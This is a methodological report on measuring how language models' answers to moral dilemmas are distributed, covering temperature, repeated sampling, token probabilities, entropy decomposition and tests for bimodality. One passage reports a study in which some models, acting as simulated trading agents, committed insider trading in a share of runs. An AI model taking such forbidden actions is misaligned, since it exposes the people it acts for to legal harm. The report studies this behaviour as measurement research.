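# How to Probe and Interpret the Distribution of Language Model Answers to Moral Conflicts

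## What a distribution of moral answers is

A large language model is a program that takes a passage of text, the prompt, and produces a continuation. The same model can answer the same moral question differently on different occasions. Asking the question a hundred times, or in twenty different wordings, produces a collection of answers, some more frequent than others. This collection, with the frequency of each answer, is a distribution. It has a peak wherever one answer, or one region of a rating scale, is more frequent than its neighbours. A distribution with two separate peaks and few answers between them is bimodal.

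### How a model produces an answer

Language models work on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives the usual vocabulary size as 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Given a prompt, the network scores every token as a possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. In Barolo's example, after "The study found that", a model might give 8% to "participants", 6% to "women" and smaller shares to thousands of other tokens. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until it picks a special end token or reaches a length limit.

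The program usually picks each token by sampling, which means drawing it at random, weighted by the probabilities. An early draw affects everything after it. If a reply begins with "Yes", the model computes the probabilities for later tokens given that beginning.

A setting called temperature controls how much room chance has. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives the standard formula for the probability of a token *t*:

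$$p(t) = \frac{\exp(z_t/T)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(z_{t'}/T)}$$

Here $z_t$ is the token's score and $T$ is the temperature. Suppose only two answers are possible and the model gives them probabilities of 60% and 40% at $T = 1$. With the same scores, the leading answer's probability is 98% at $T = 0.1$, 69% at $T = 0.5$, and 55% at $T = 2$. Two researchers could therefore report quite different distributions for the same model and question just because they chose different temperatures.

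Temperature has a less regular effect on longer replies. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) tested models in a scenario where a simulated trading agent can commit insider trading. They ran it 300 times at each temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. DeepSeek V3.1 broke the law in 5.3% of runs at temperature 0 and in 53.3% at 0.6, then less often at higher temperatures. Mistral Small 3.2 did so in 59% to 76% of runs, slightly less often as the temperature rose. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B refused at every temperature. With two one-token answers, raising the temperature can only move the split towards 50:50, so DeepSeek's rise and fall probably comes from random variation in the text before the decision.

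At temperature 0 the program always picks the highest-scoring token, so identical prompts should give identical replies, but often they don't. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the problem mainly to server load. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order can change the sum slightly, and with it which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher. Libert and colleagues repeated their 300 runs six times at fixed temperatures and saw the rate vary by 3 to 10 percentage points. Lowering the temperature did not reduce that variation.

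Researchers cannot always choose the temperature. Claude Opus 5 returns an error if a request sets it to anything but the default, according to Anthropic's *Migration guide*. GPT-5.4 lets users set the temperature and see token probabilities only when its reasoning is switched off, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*. A distribution collected from such a model reflects both the model and its provider's settings.

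"Reasoning" here means a chain of thought, the text that a model writes before its answer. Because this text also consists of sampled tokens, it can differ between runs and lead to different answers. Activations are the numbers that the network computes internally while it processes text. They exist before the program draws the next token, so they may carry information that no single reply shows.

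### Clear and ambiguous conflicts

Here, a moral conflict is a case in which two values that people expect the model to respect support different answers. Some conflicts are easy to resolve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* begins with Plato's example of a person who has borrowed a weapon from a friend who is now out of his mind. Returning it would repay a debt, but keeping it would protect people from harm, and nearly everyone agrees that protecting people matters more in this case. In a harder example from Jean-Paul Sartre, a student in wartime France wants to fight the Germans, who killed his brother, but his mother lives with him and he is her one consolation.

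Many philosophers call a conflict a "genuine dilemma" only if neither requirement overrides the other. It is disputed whether Sartre's case qualifies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that not knowing which obligation prevails does not show that neither does. Likewise, an even split in a model's answers does not show that the question has no right answer.

Some test sets for language models contain a similar contrast. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tested 28 models on the MoralChoice survey, which has 687 clear scenarios and 680 ambiguous ones. In a clear one, a driver approaches a pedestrian who is crossing the street and can either slow down or accelerate. In an ambiguous one, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks her child to help her die. The driver's case is clear because nothing of value favours accelerating,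 so it is hardly a conflict, whereas in Plato's case two real values conflict and one outweighs the other. Other collections leave out the easy cases. *DailyDilemmas* (Chiu, Jiang and Choi, 2024) contains 1,360 everyday situations without a definitive right answer, such as whether a guest should eat a disliked dish that a friend worked hard to prepare, which sets care against honesty.

Models tend to spread their answers more in ambiguous scenarios, but a wide spread does not by itself show that a question was hard. Most of the 28 models chose the commonsense action in clear scenarios and divided their answers in ambiguous ones, although several proprietary models had firm preferences even in the ambiguous ones. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) added irrelevant text to MoralChoice scenarios. This text moved GPT-4.1's choice probabilities by 10 to 11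 percentage points on average in ambiguous cases and by at most 1.4 points in clear ones. But the choice probabilities of Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, moved more in clear cases (22 to 31 points) than in ambiguous ones (15 to 16).

### Levels of distribution

The rest of this report uses an invented example. A nurse notices that a colleague has made a dosing error. The patient came to no harm, and the colleague asks the nurse to keep quiet. Honesty and patient safety are reasons to report the error, while loyalty and compassion are reasons to keep quiet. A researcher describes the same facts in two wordings, A and B, and runs each wording 100 times on each of two imaginary models, M and N. In every reply, the model chooses either "report" or "keep quiet".

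| Invented model | "Report" under wording A | "Report" under wording B | "Report" in all 200 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 95 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| N | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 100 of 200 |

M and N have identical totals but behave differently. Someone who knows which wording was used can predict M's answer correctly 95% of the time, but N's only 50% of the time.

The within-prompt distribution is the spread of answers when one exact prompt is run many times. M gives one dominant answer under each wording, while N splits evenly. Real models also differ considerably in this spread. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) asked four models to assign blame in everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum, using five possible verdicts. The study sampled each model 15 times on each of 200 conflicts and computed the entropy of the verdicts,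 a measure of spread scaled from 0 (always the same verdict) to 1 (all five equally likely). GPT-4.1 averaged 0.043 and DeepSeek V3 averaged 0.157.

The across-wording distribution is the spread of answers, or of answer probabilities, over different wordings of the same dilemma. M's rates lie at opposite ends of the scale and N's coincide. The question "does this model have two peaks?" thus gets opposite replies at the two levels: M is divided between wordings and settled within each, while N is divided within each wording and steady between them. (Two wordings are enough to illustrate the difference, but far too few to establish a pattern in a real model.)

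Real models can come very close to M, as an experiment by Libert and colleagues shows. They placed nine frontier models in three simulated jobs, each ending in a choice between two defensible actions. They rewrote every scenario in five ways without altering the morally relevant facts, set the stakes at five levels, and ran each combination 100 times at temperature 0.7. In the most extreme case, Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of choosing an action differed by 99 percentage points between two rewritings with the same stakes. Eight of the nine models had at least one such gap of more than 50 points.

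Other results show less sensitivity to wording. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared five model families on ten pairs of paraphrases, and each family gave both versions the same verdict in at least nine pairs. Ten pairs leave a margin of error of roughly 20 points, and single verdicts give only a coarse measure of rates, but the finding suggests that M's behaviour is far from universal. Answers also vary when the prompt stays the same, which limits what one can conclude from a change of wording. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that small surface edits changed 7.5% of verdicts, but verdicts also varied between runs of the same prompt in 4% to 13% of cases. Most of the changes after surface edits may therefore be ordinary run-to-run variation. Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3% of verdicts, which is well beyond that range.

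The pooled distribution combines all answers, whatever the wording, scenario or model they came from. It is the easiest distribution to report and also to misread. The result depends partly on how much weight the analyst gives each form of the question, as Scherrer and colleagues acknowledge. If wording A made up 80% of the runs, M's pooled rate of reporting would be 77% instead of 50% without any change in M, while N's would still be 50%.

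A summary score can also involve pooling. Libert and colleagues compute "decisiveness" from rates already averaged over the five rewritings, so M and N would both receive the lowest possible score. In their scenario about a financial firm's data policy, six of the nine models scored below 0.20, and the researchers infer that the same prompt produces opposite verdicts about half the time. That description fits N, but a model like M would have scored just as low. Distinguishing the two requires their separate stability score, which compares the rewritings with one another.

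Answers also vary across scenarios and across models, and pooling over either can create peaks that are no cause for concern. In a scenario about selling an upgrade to a confused elderly customer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the sale in 96% of runs at the lowest price and in 2% at the highest. Pooled, those runs would look sharply divided, but the model was responding to the price, which ought to matter. In the data-policy scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed the requested detail almost every time, while Kimi K2.6 withheld it in 85% to 90% of runs. A chart combining both models' answers would show a much sharper division than either model has on its own.

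### Why the shape matters

A person seeking advice normally sees a single draw. Asking again is a fairly good check with N, since two runs disagree half the time. With M, two runs of the same wording agree about nine times in ten, so asking again falsely reassures the user, when the other wording would have produced the opposite advice about nine times in ten. Users have no reason to suspect that their phrasing determined the advice. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva raise a fairness concern, because the advice people get may then depend on how well they present their case.

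Developers publish principles for their models to follow, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, and need to know whether the models follow them. Chiu and colleagues compared such documents with the choices of two models. GPT-4-turbo tended to favour transparency over privacy, although OpenAI's principles included protecting people's privacy. A mismatch like this could come from a firm contrary preference or from choices that shift with the wording, and you cannot tell which from a total over many dilemmas. In the nurse's case, a developer who wants errors reported and tests only wording A would approve M. Libert and colleagues suggest training a model that behaves like M to be consistent across wordings, and training one that behaves like N to make a firm choice or consistently defer to a human.

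The pooled figure is close to useless for a researcher who wants to attribute values to a model. *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* (Shi and Scherrer, 2024) sorts models by how certain they are within one form of a question and how consistent they are across forms. It interprets N's pattern, uncertain but consistent, as the absence of a strong opinion. It calls M's pattern hard to interpret, since the cause might have nothing to do with morality. A model that always picks the first option would look certain under each form and would reverse its answer whenever the order changed. Libert and colleagues leave open whether an unstable model has an underlying policy that the wording obscures, or has no policy beyond its responses to particular wordings. Their data fit both. To tell such possibilities apart, a researcher needs the answers recorded prompt by prompt, either as counts from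 repeated runs or as probabilities taken directly from the model. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) uses both methods.

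## Choosing dilemmas and estimating how answers are distributed

Before collecting answers, a researcher has to choose the dilemmas and decide how the model may reply. Both decisions limit the shapes a distribution can take. A question with two options cannot produce a peak at "undecided", and dilemmas with one sensible answer tend to produce a single peak in any capable model.

### Sources of dilemmas

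Many studies borrow vignettes (short descriptions of a situation that end in a choice) from research on people, which gives them a human baseline. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gave language models 14 pairs of patients competing for one donated kidney, taken from an earlier study of human participants. In nine pairs the patients differ in one respect (age, drinking or number of dependents), and in five they differ in several. A further experiment compared pairs on which nearly all human respondents had agreed with pairs that had divided them, so the researchers knew from data which cases were controversial.

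*CLASH* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) collects 345 longer dilemmas from public websites, all with high stakes such as loss of life or large sums of money. Longer texts include the incidental detail of real situations, which short vignettes often leave out. Omitting it may spare the model some of the work of identifying the relevant facts. *Discerning What Matters* (2025), which takes 12 vignettes from existing collections, raises the question of whether models look more competent when a vignette already singles out those facts.

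Language models can write many more dilemmas. To build the MoralChoice survey, Scherrer and colleagues started from the philosopher Bernard Gert's ten rules of common morality, such as "do not kill". For the clear scenarios, they had GPT-4 write 1,142 drafts, each with one acceptable action and one that breaks a rule. Three annotators judged each draft that passed a manual check, and the researchers kept the 687 that a majority found clear. For the ambiguous scenarios, they wrote 100 by hand, used an older OpenAI model to expand these to 2,000, and kept 680 after removing duplicates and incoherent texts. They did not hold a similar vote on the ambiguous scenarios, so they relied on their judgement more than on measured disagreement to classify them as ambiguous.

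A factorial set takes one dilemma and varies its features systematically. The five rewritings and five levels of stakes in Libert and colleagues' experiment are two such features. In their chemical-spill scenario, the breach is contained at the lowest level, while at the highest the spill poisons a wildlife reserve and a nearby school. A third feature determines whether there is a conflict at all. By default both actions are defensible, but in one variant the authorities and everyone affected favour acting, and in another they all oppose it.

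This last feature is a useful control. If the patient, the hospital and even the colleague all want the nurse to report the dosing error, and a model still divides its answers, a conflict between honesty and loyalty cannot be the reason. The drawback is that fully crossing five wordings, five levels and three variants gives 75 prompts, so running each 100 times produces 7,500 replies per model for a single dilemma.

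### Answer formats

Forced choice is the simplest format. In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), each prompt describes two wrongs, and the model must reply with only the number of the worse one. Each pair appears in both orders, because the order of the options can affect the answer. Such replies are easy to collect and count, but they don't show how strong a preference is. A model may answer "1" every time whether it rates the first act as slightly worse or far worse.

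A graded scale captures some of that difference. *Beyond Sycophancy* uses a seven-point scale and measures how extreme an answer is by its distance from the midpoint, 4. Averages can mislead on such scales. If a model answers 1 in half of its runs and 7 in the other half, the mean is 4, even though the model never gave that answer.

A gap in the middle of a model's ratings can also mislead, because it may reflect how the model uses scales rather than two opposed judgements. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (Kamath, Madathil and colleagues, 2026), people and eight reasoning models rated from 0 to 100 how likely one everyday event was to follow from another, such as heavier traffic after an accident. The human ratings had three peaks when pooled over all 210 items, although the ratings for each single item were consistent with one peak. The models rarely used the middle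 of the scale.

Free text is closest to what users see, but someone has to decide which option each reply chose. Suppose a model advises the nurse to talk to the colleague first and report the error only if the colleague refuses to. One coder might count this as "report" and another as a non-answer. If many replies take this form, the coding rule determines which answer appears most common. Scherrer and colleagues used rules that matched phrases in the replies to the two actions, and suggested clustering or a second language model as alternatives.

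### Options for indecision

A forced choice cannot show whether a model would decline to choose if allowed. In the first version of the kidney study, Dickerson and colleagues asked each model the 14 questions 60 times and required it to pick a patient. Across all pairs, the less popular patient received 17.3% of human answers, while the share of model answers ranged from 0.2% for Llama 3.3 70B to 6.2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The comparison is indirect because the human figure reflects disagreement between people, while each model's figure reflects variation across repeated runs of one system.

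The researchers then added the option of flipping a coin, which lets a single respondent express indecision. People used it fairly evenly across the scenarios, but the models hardly ever did. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it more than the other models, but still much less than people. They also tried other descriptions of the third option: both patients deserve the kidney, neither does, they are too similar, or more information is needed. The wording made some difference for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but indecision remained rare overall.

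Training on human decisions made the models express indecision more often, but mostly in the wrong cases. The team fine-tuned (further trained) four open models on choices by 132 people, using 30 decisions from each person and keeping 10 for testing. None of the models had expressed indecision before. Afterwards they often did, but more than 60% of their undecided answers were in cases where the person had chosen a patient. They also failed to express indecision in more than 75% of the cases where the person had been undecided.

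A follow-up study, *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026), found nearly the opposite behaviour. It described two patients who needed a kidney and were identical except that one had a history of smoking, heavy drinking or drug use. That patient had since stopped and had the same medical prospects as the other. Respondents could choose either patient or "decide randomly". Across 19 configurations of 12 models, 82.6% of answers were to decide randomly, whereas 67.6% of human participants gave the kidney to the patient without the history.

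The label on the option does not explain the reversal. In a check with five of the models, the third option received 79.3% of answers when labelled "decide randomly", 73.5% when labelled "flip a coin" and 59.1% when labelled "decline to choose". Hosseini and colleagues attribute the reversal to the scenarios. In the earlier study, the patients differed in ways that many people consider relevant, such as age, while in the later one they differed only in past behaviour. This is plausible, but only Llama 3.3 70B appears in both studies, so newer training may account for part of the difference.

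The models in the follow-up also rated deciding on the basis of past behaviour as more unfair than people did, at 5.6 versus 3.9 on a seven-point scale. For them, a lottery seems to have been the fair answer, so a peak on "decide randomly" can reflect a firm moral view. In the nurse's case, a single "undecided" option would combine replies that the reasons balance, that the facts are insufficient, and that the model will not give advice. Offering these separately would make the result easier to interpret.

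Lee and colleagues include cases where indecision is the correct answer. For each of their 345 dilemmas, they wrote 11 descriptions of a character's values, for a total of 3,795 perspectives. The model is asked whether the character would find an action acceptable and can answer "Yes", "No" or "Ambiguous". "Ambiguous" is correct when the character gives equal weight to both sides.

GPT-5 answered 24% of these cases correctly, Claude Sonnet 4 answered 51%, and a Mistral model, the best of the 14, answered 63%. Guessing would score 33%. GPT-5 scored 95% when the character saw both sides but gave one priority, so its errors came mostly from giving definite answers where the description called for "Ambiguous".

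These scores measure how a model reads someone else's ambivalence, which may differ from how it handles a conflict of its own. The models also ran at temperature 0, so the results don't show how a model's answers to the same prompt are distributed. Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek 3.1 often hedged in their written reasoning, with phrases such as "might be acceptable", and then gave a definite "Yes" or "No", a mismatch that counts of final answers would miss.

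### The statistical method of MoralChoice

Scherrer and colleagues' lasting contribution was a way to turn varied replies into a distribution over actions. "Report it", "I would tell the supervisor" and "A" may all express the same choice. The action likelihood adds up the probabilities of all such replies. For a scenario $x$ and an action $a$, it is

$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c(a)} p(s \mid x)$$

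where $s$ is a possible reply and $c(a)$ is the set of replies that express a preference for $a$. The action entropy measures how widely the model spreads its choices:

$$H(x) = -\sum_a p(a \mid x)\,\log_2 p(a \mid x)$$

With two actions, the entropy of the model's answers ranges from 0 bits, when the model always chooses the same action, to 1 bit, when it chooses each action equally often. An 80:20 split gives about 0.72 bits.

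These two quantities describe one form of the question. To cover several forms, the marginal action likelihood takes a weighted average:

$$p(a \mid Z) = \sum_{z \in Z} p(a \mid z(x))\,p(z)$$

Here $Z$ is the set of question forms, $z(x)$ is the scenario in form $z$, and $p(z)$ is the weight that the analyst gives that form. The marginal action entropy applies the entropy formula to this average. For the invented model M (95:5 under one wording, 5:95 under the other), the action entropy is 0.29 bits in each wording and the marginal entropy is 1 bit. For N, all these values are 1 bit. (The next section uses such differences to separate the sources of spread.)

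Nobody can list every possible reply, so the researchers estimated the likelihoods by sampling. They used three templates, in which the model had to choose between A and B, repeat its preferred action, or say whether one action was preferable to the other. Each template presented the two actions in both orders, which gave six equally weighted question forms. They ran each form at temperature 1, 10 times for ambiguous scenarios and 5 times for clear ones, so each ambiguous scenario produced 60 replies per model.

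Their treatment of non-answers can distort the shape of the distribution. They excluded invalid replies from the calculation, and if a model gave no valid reply to one form of a scenario, they assigned that form a likelihood of 0.5. A model that refused every time would therefore look evenly divided. They also instructed some models not to decline moral questions, which kept such cases rare but changed the behaviour under study. Reporting non-answers as a separate category avoids both problems.

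The seven models with firm preferences in ambiguous scenarios had an average marginal entropy of 0.7, or roughly an 80:20 split. Four of these, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed closely. For example, all four preferred refusing to help the terminally ill mother die. The researchers suspected that training on human preferences caused this agreement, but did not test this.

Later studies kept the approach but changed many details. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* applied the marginal measure to GPT-4.1 and three small open models. Libert and colleagues ran each prompt 100 times instead of 5 or 10. Lee and colleagues objected to allowing only two options and added "Ambiguous". *Beyond Sycophancy* used a graded scale and took its distributions from token probabilities for every model except Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it sampled 20 times.

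### First-token probabilities

If a prompt demands a single letter or number, the model's probabilities for the first token already give a distribution over the answers. One call is enough, and there is no sampling error. The procedure in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) is typical. The researchers request the 20 most probable first tokens, discard those that are not valid option letters, and rescale the rest to add up to one. In the notation of *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), the rescaled probability of a letter $\ell$ is

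$$\hat{p}(\ell) = \frac{P(\ell)}{\sum_{\ell' \in L} P(\ell')}$$

where $L$ is the set of valid letters among the returned tokens.

Rescaling the probabilities of the valid answers to sum to 100% can hide non-answers. Suppose the model gives 30% to "A" (report), 10% to "B" (keep quiet) and 60% to words such as "I" or "This", which might begin a refusal or a discussion. After rescaling, "A" has 75% and "B" has 25%, although most replies would not start with either letter. A careful report would also give the total probability of the valid letters before rescaling, here 40%.

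Estimating the probability of options outside the top 20 tokens requires a further assumption. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* follows an earlier method that divides the leftover probability equally among the missing options, but gives none of them more than the least likely option that did appear. This could greatly overstate the probability of a rare answer. Suppose A has 70%, B has 20%, C is missing, and the 20 returned tokens add up to 94%. The method assigns C the remaining 6%, which becomes 6.25% after the three options are rescaled to total 100%. But the other 18 returned tokens share only 4%, so the least likely of them has at most 0.22%, and C must be even less likely.

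A more basic limitation is that the first token comes before any written reasoning. If the model has to answer at once, the probabilities show what it would choose without reasoning. If it may reason first, the first token is merely the start of its chain of thought. As *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* points out, neither the raw nor the rescaled probability measures the answer that such a model eventually gives. That answer has the distribution

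$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\,p(a \mid x, r)$$

where $r$ is a possible chain of thought. Suppose that 60% of a model's chains of thought about the nurse focus on patient safety and lead it to report the error 99% of the time, while 40% focus on loyalty and lead it to report 1% of the time. The model will report in about 60% of runs. Its first-token probability for "report", with reasoning switched off, could be 90% or 20%, because nothing in the formula ties the two together.

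The researcher has to sample many chains of thought, because the probability of an answer at the end of one chain depends on that chain. In this example, it would be either 99% or 1%, and the model would look certain either way. Kamath and colleagues chose repeated sampling partly for this reason and partly because most leading reasoning models do not expose their token probabilities.

The two methods can also give different results when a model answers without long reasoning. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) cites earlier work in which the first-token answer and the written answer differed in more than 60% of cases on one dataset of subjective questions. The written answers were also more stable when the prompt changed slightly.

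### Repeated sampling

Repeated sampling means running the whole process many times, including any reasoning, and counting the answers. Each run should start a new conversation, because earlier answers can influence later ones. Both kidney studies kept one conversation going within each session, since a human participant would remember earlier questions, and started a new one for the next session. Hosseini and colleagues checked the effect by asking every question in isolation. Ratings moved by an average of 0.44 points on the five-point scale and 0.56 on the seven-point scale. These shifts didn't change the main findings, but they would matter to someone locating the peak of a distribution.

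A study needs more runs to reliably detect rarer answers. If an answer has a true frequency $f$, the chance that it never appears in $n$ independent runs is $(1-f)^n$. An answer with a frequency of 10% has about a 12% chance ($0.9^{20}$) of never appearing in 20 runs, and about a 1 in 38,000 chance of never appearing in 100.

| Runs of one prompt | Chance of missing a 10% answer | Chance of missing a 2% answer | Largest margin of error (95%) |
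|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 82% | about ±31 points |
| 20 | 12% | 67% | about ±22 points |
| 100 | 0.003% | 13% | about ±10 points |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | practically 0 | about ±3 points |

The margin of error is largest for an even split, the case of most interest here. If a model's true split is 50:50, twenty runs could easily come out at 70:30.

Seeing an answer once is also weaker evidence than finding a peak. In 20 runs, an answer with a true frequency of 10% appears three or more times only about a third of the time. Even if all runs agree, the model may still sometimes give the other answer. At the 95% confidence level, the other answer could have a true frequency of up to 26% after ten identical replies, and up to 3% after 100.

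The right number of calls depends on the research question. To replicate an earlier study, *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) made 1,000 calls per model for each of two trolley dilemmas, in which sacrificing one person saves several. It then tested different wordings with 100 calls per combination, which was ample because the effects were 69 to 100 percentage points.

### Asking the model to state a distribution

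A third method is to ask the model for percentages, such as an estimate that 60% of answers to the nurse's question would favour reporting. This takes one call and doesn't require access to token probabilities.

In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) tested how reproducible models' stated distributions are, using travel, restaurant and product choices. In the main experiment, models assigned probabilities to 300 possible destination airports. Each model's most probable destinations stabilized quickly over 20 repeats, but they differed between models, and even Llama models of different sizes rarely named the same top five. A stable stated distribution may therefore reflect the particular model more than the population it is supposed to describe.

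Asking a model to state a distribution can still predict people's answers better than sampling the model's answers. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, compared the two methods on 100 questions from American opinion surveys. They measured error by total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. The average distance from the real answers was 0.46 when GPT-4o played 100 survey respondents in turn, and 0.22 when it estimated the percentages directly.

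A model's estimate of what people think may not match its own choices. It could state that opinion on the nurse's case is split 60:40 and still recommend reporting in all 100 runs. Both figures could be accurate, because the 60:40 split describes people's opinions rather than the model's advice. Even if a researcher asks the model what it would recommend, its answer is a prediction that the researcher would have to check against repeated runs.

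### Collapse onto one answer

In several experiments, models could describe a distribution of answers but failed to produce one. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o explicit target distributions and asked for one draw per call, with 200 calls for each target. One target put half the probability on option 1, half on option 5 and none on the three options between them. GPT-4o avoided the middle options but chose option 1 every time. With a 70:30 target, it always chose the more probable option, and it switched options when the researchers reversed the percentages.

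Raising the temperature could not fix this. On some targets, the leading option scored more than 14 above the next one, which means odds of over a million to one at temperature 1. Turning a gap of 14 into a 70:30 split would require a temperature of about 17, according to the formula in the previous section, but the highest setting available was 2.

*Failure to Mix* (Yang and Zhang, 2025) found a similar pattern across eight models. Yang and Zhang asked the models to answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise, and varied the probability from 0 to 100%. At around 50%, the models switched from almost never answering "1" to almost always answering it. When asked for "1" in 49% of cases, they answered "0" nearly every time. Raising the temperature to its maximum made essentially no difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

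The same thing happened when models worked out the target themselves. In a genetics task, five models correctly reasoned that they should assign an ambiguous piece of data to gene A with 40% probability, but then almost always chose gene B.

Tuning a model to follow instructions appears to make the problem worse. Jang and colleagues compared three base models, which are trained to predict text, with their tuned versions on five target distributions. The average distance from the target rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen. For OLMo 2, whose developers released a version from every stage of training, the distance grew with each stage of tuning. Further training on ordinary text and code did not have this effect on Qwen.

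Yang and Zhang suspect that the cause is reinforcement learning on questions with one correct answer, which rewards a model for repeating its best guess. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the tuned Mistral model also got worse, and its developer describes no reinforcement learning stage.

The effect is weaker in some newer models. On the same 50:50 target between options 1 and 5, GPT-5.4's most common answer made up 65% of its replies, compared with 100% for GPT-4o and 95% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But GPT-5.4 still missed other targets by a wide margin, and not all newer models vary their answers more. For example, when Kamath and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for their likelihood ratings, it gave almost exactly the same number for each item every time.

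### One peak and moral certainty

Answers to moral dilemmas are often as concentrated as the answers in these experiments, which mostly involve numbers, coin flips and survey questions. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) ran four models 100 times on each version of three trade-offs: many people against few, young against old, and higher against lower status. In 302 of 576 combinations of model and version, all 100 answers were the same. The share of such unanimous results ranged from 33% for Mistral Large to 64% for GPT-4o, and from 40% for the age trade-off to 70% for the trade-off between many and few. All models ran at a temperature of 0.7, so differences in the temperature setting cannot explain this variation. The content of the dilemma evidently affects how concentrated the answers are, even in models that tend to repeat a single answer.

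A single peak in the answer distribution is weak evidence of moral certainty. Suppose one model weighs the nurse's reasons at 51 to 49 in favour of reporting, and another at 99 to 1. If each always gives the answer with more support, both will choose reporting in every run, and their distributions will be identical. A third model might also choose "report" every time, but only because it is the first option listed.

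Always acting on a slight preference is not necessarily a fault. Someone who finds the case for reporting marginally stronger has no obvious reason to recommend silence half the time, and nobody asked the model to randomise its answers, whereas Yang and Zhang did ask for this. But it is hard to infer the strength of a preference from how often the model acts on it. A collapsed model's answers can also form two peaks if its single answer changes with the wording, as M's nearly does.

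Changing the facts gives better evidence of how close the balance is. In Yang and Zhang's experiment, 100 runs with a target of 49% looked almost the same as 100 runs with a target of 10%, but raising the target in small steps revealed a switch near 50%. A researcher could vary the harm to the patient from none to severe to find where the model's advice changes. If the model recommends silence when there was no harm and reporting after an hour's nausea, the original case was probably close to the balance point. If it recommends reporting at every level, whichever option comes first, there is much stronger evidence that it strongly prefers reporting.

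## Measuring the shape and testing for two peaks

The hypothetical models M and N both report the dosing error in 100 of 200 runs and differ only in their separate counts for wordings A and B. Researchers can summarize those counts as entropy values and compare them across models, but they need different tests to establish whether the answers form two peaks.

### Splitting entropy by wording

Let $H(p)$ be the entropy of the answer, in bits, if a model reports the error with probability $p$. Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2026), in *Dropouts in Confidence*, use it to define three quantities. With $X$ for the prompt, $Y$ for the answer and $E$ for the average over prompts, they are

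$$H(Y) = H(E[p]), \qquad H(Y|X) = E[H(p)], \qquad I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y|X)$$

The total entropy $H(Y)$ is the marginal action entropy from the previous section, and the conditional entropy $H(Y|X)$ is the action entropy averaged over prompts. The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ is $H(Y) - H(Y|X)$.

| Invented model | Rate of "report" under A and B | Total entropy | Conditional entropy | Mutual information |
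|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 95%, 5% | 1 bit | 0.29 bits | 0.71 bits |
| N | 50%, 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Total entropy measures how uncertain someone is about a model's answer when they don't know which wording it received. For both models, this uncertainty is the same as for a fair coin toss. Conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains once they know the wording, and mutual information is the difference between the two. Knowing the wording removes 71% of the uncertainty for M and none for N.

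High mutual information between $X$ and the answer is a fault only if $X$ ought not to matter. In Libert and colleagues' scenario about the elderly customer, the mutual information between the price and Claude Sonnet 4.6's answer is appropriately high, because the price ought to affect the answer.

Mutual information also captures little of how the answers vary. Suppose one model always reports the error except under one wording in fifty, where it never does. Another reports it in 72% of runs under half of the wordings and in 28% under the rest. Both have a mutual information of about 0.14 bits, but the first has a rare, total reversal and the second a mild, widespread sensitivity to wording.

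Small samples inflate estimates of mutual information, because chance makes the counts under different wordings differ. If a researcher ran N ten times under each of 20 wordings, the estimate would average about 0.07 bits, although the true value is zero. The researcher can check how much of an estimate is due to chance by shuffling the wording labels among the answers many times and recalculating it after each shuffle.

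Entropy also ignores the order of the points on a rating scale. A model that splits its answers evenly between 1 and 7 has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does a model that splits them evenly between 3 and 4, although only the first has two separate peaks.

### The bimodality coefficient

The simplest measure of two-peakedness needs only the skewness and kurtosis of the answers. Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is and equals zero for a symmetrical one. Kurtosis is high when most answers lie close to the mean and a few lie far away. It is lowest when the answers split evenly between two points, because every answer is then equally far from the mean. The bimodality coefficient is roughly

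$$BC \approx \frac{\text{skewness}^2 + 1}{\text{kurtosis}}$$

A flat distribution scores 5/9, or about 0.56, and analysts take higher values as a sign of two peaks. According to *Good things peak in pairs* (Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues, 2013), the formula first appeared in a 1990 software manual under the heading "Miscellaneous Formulas".

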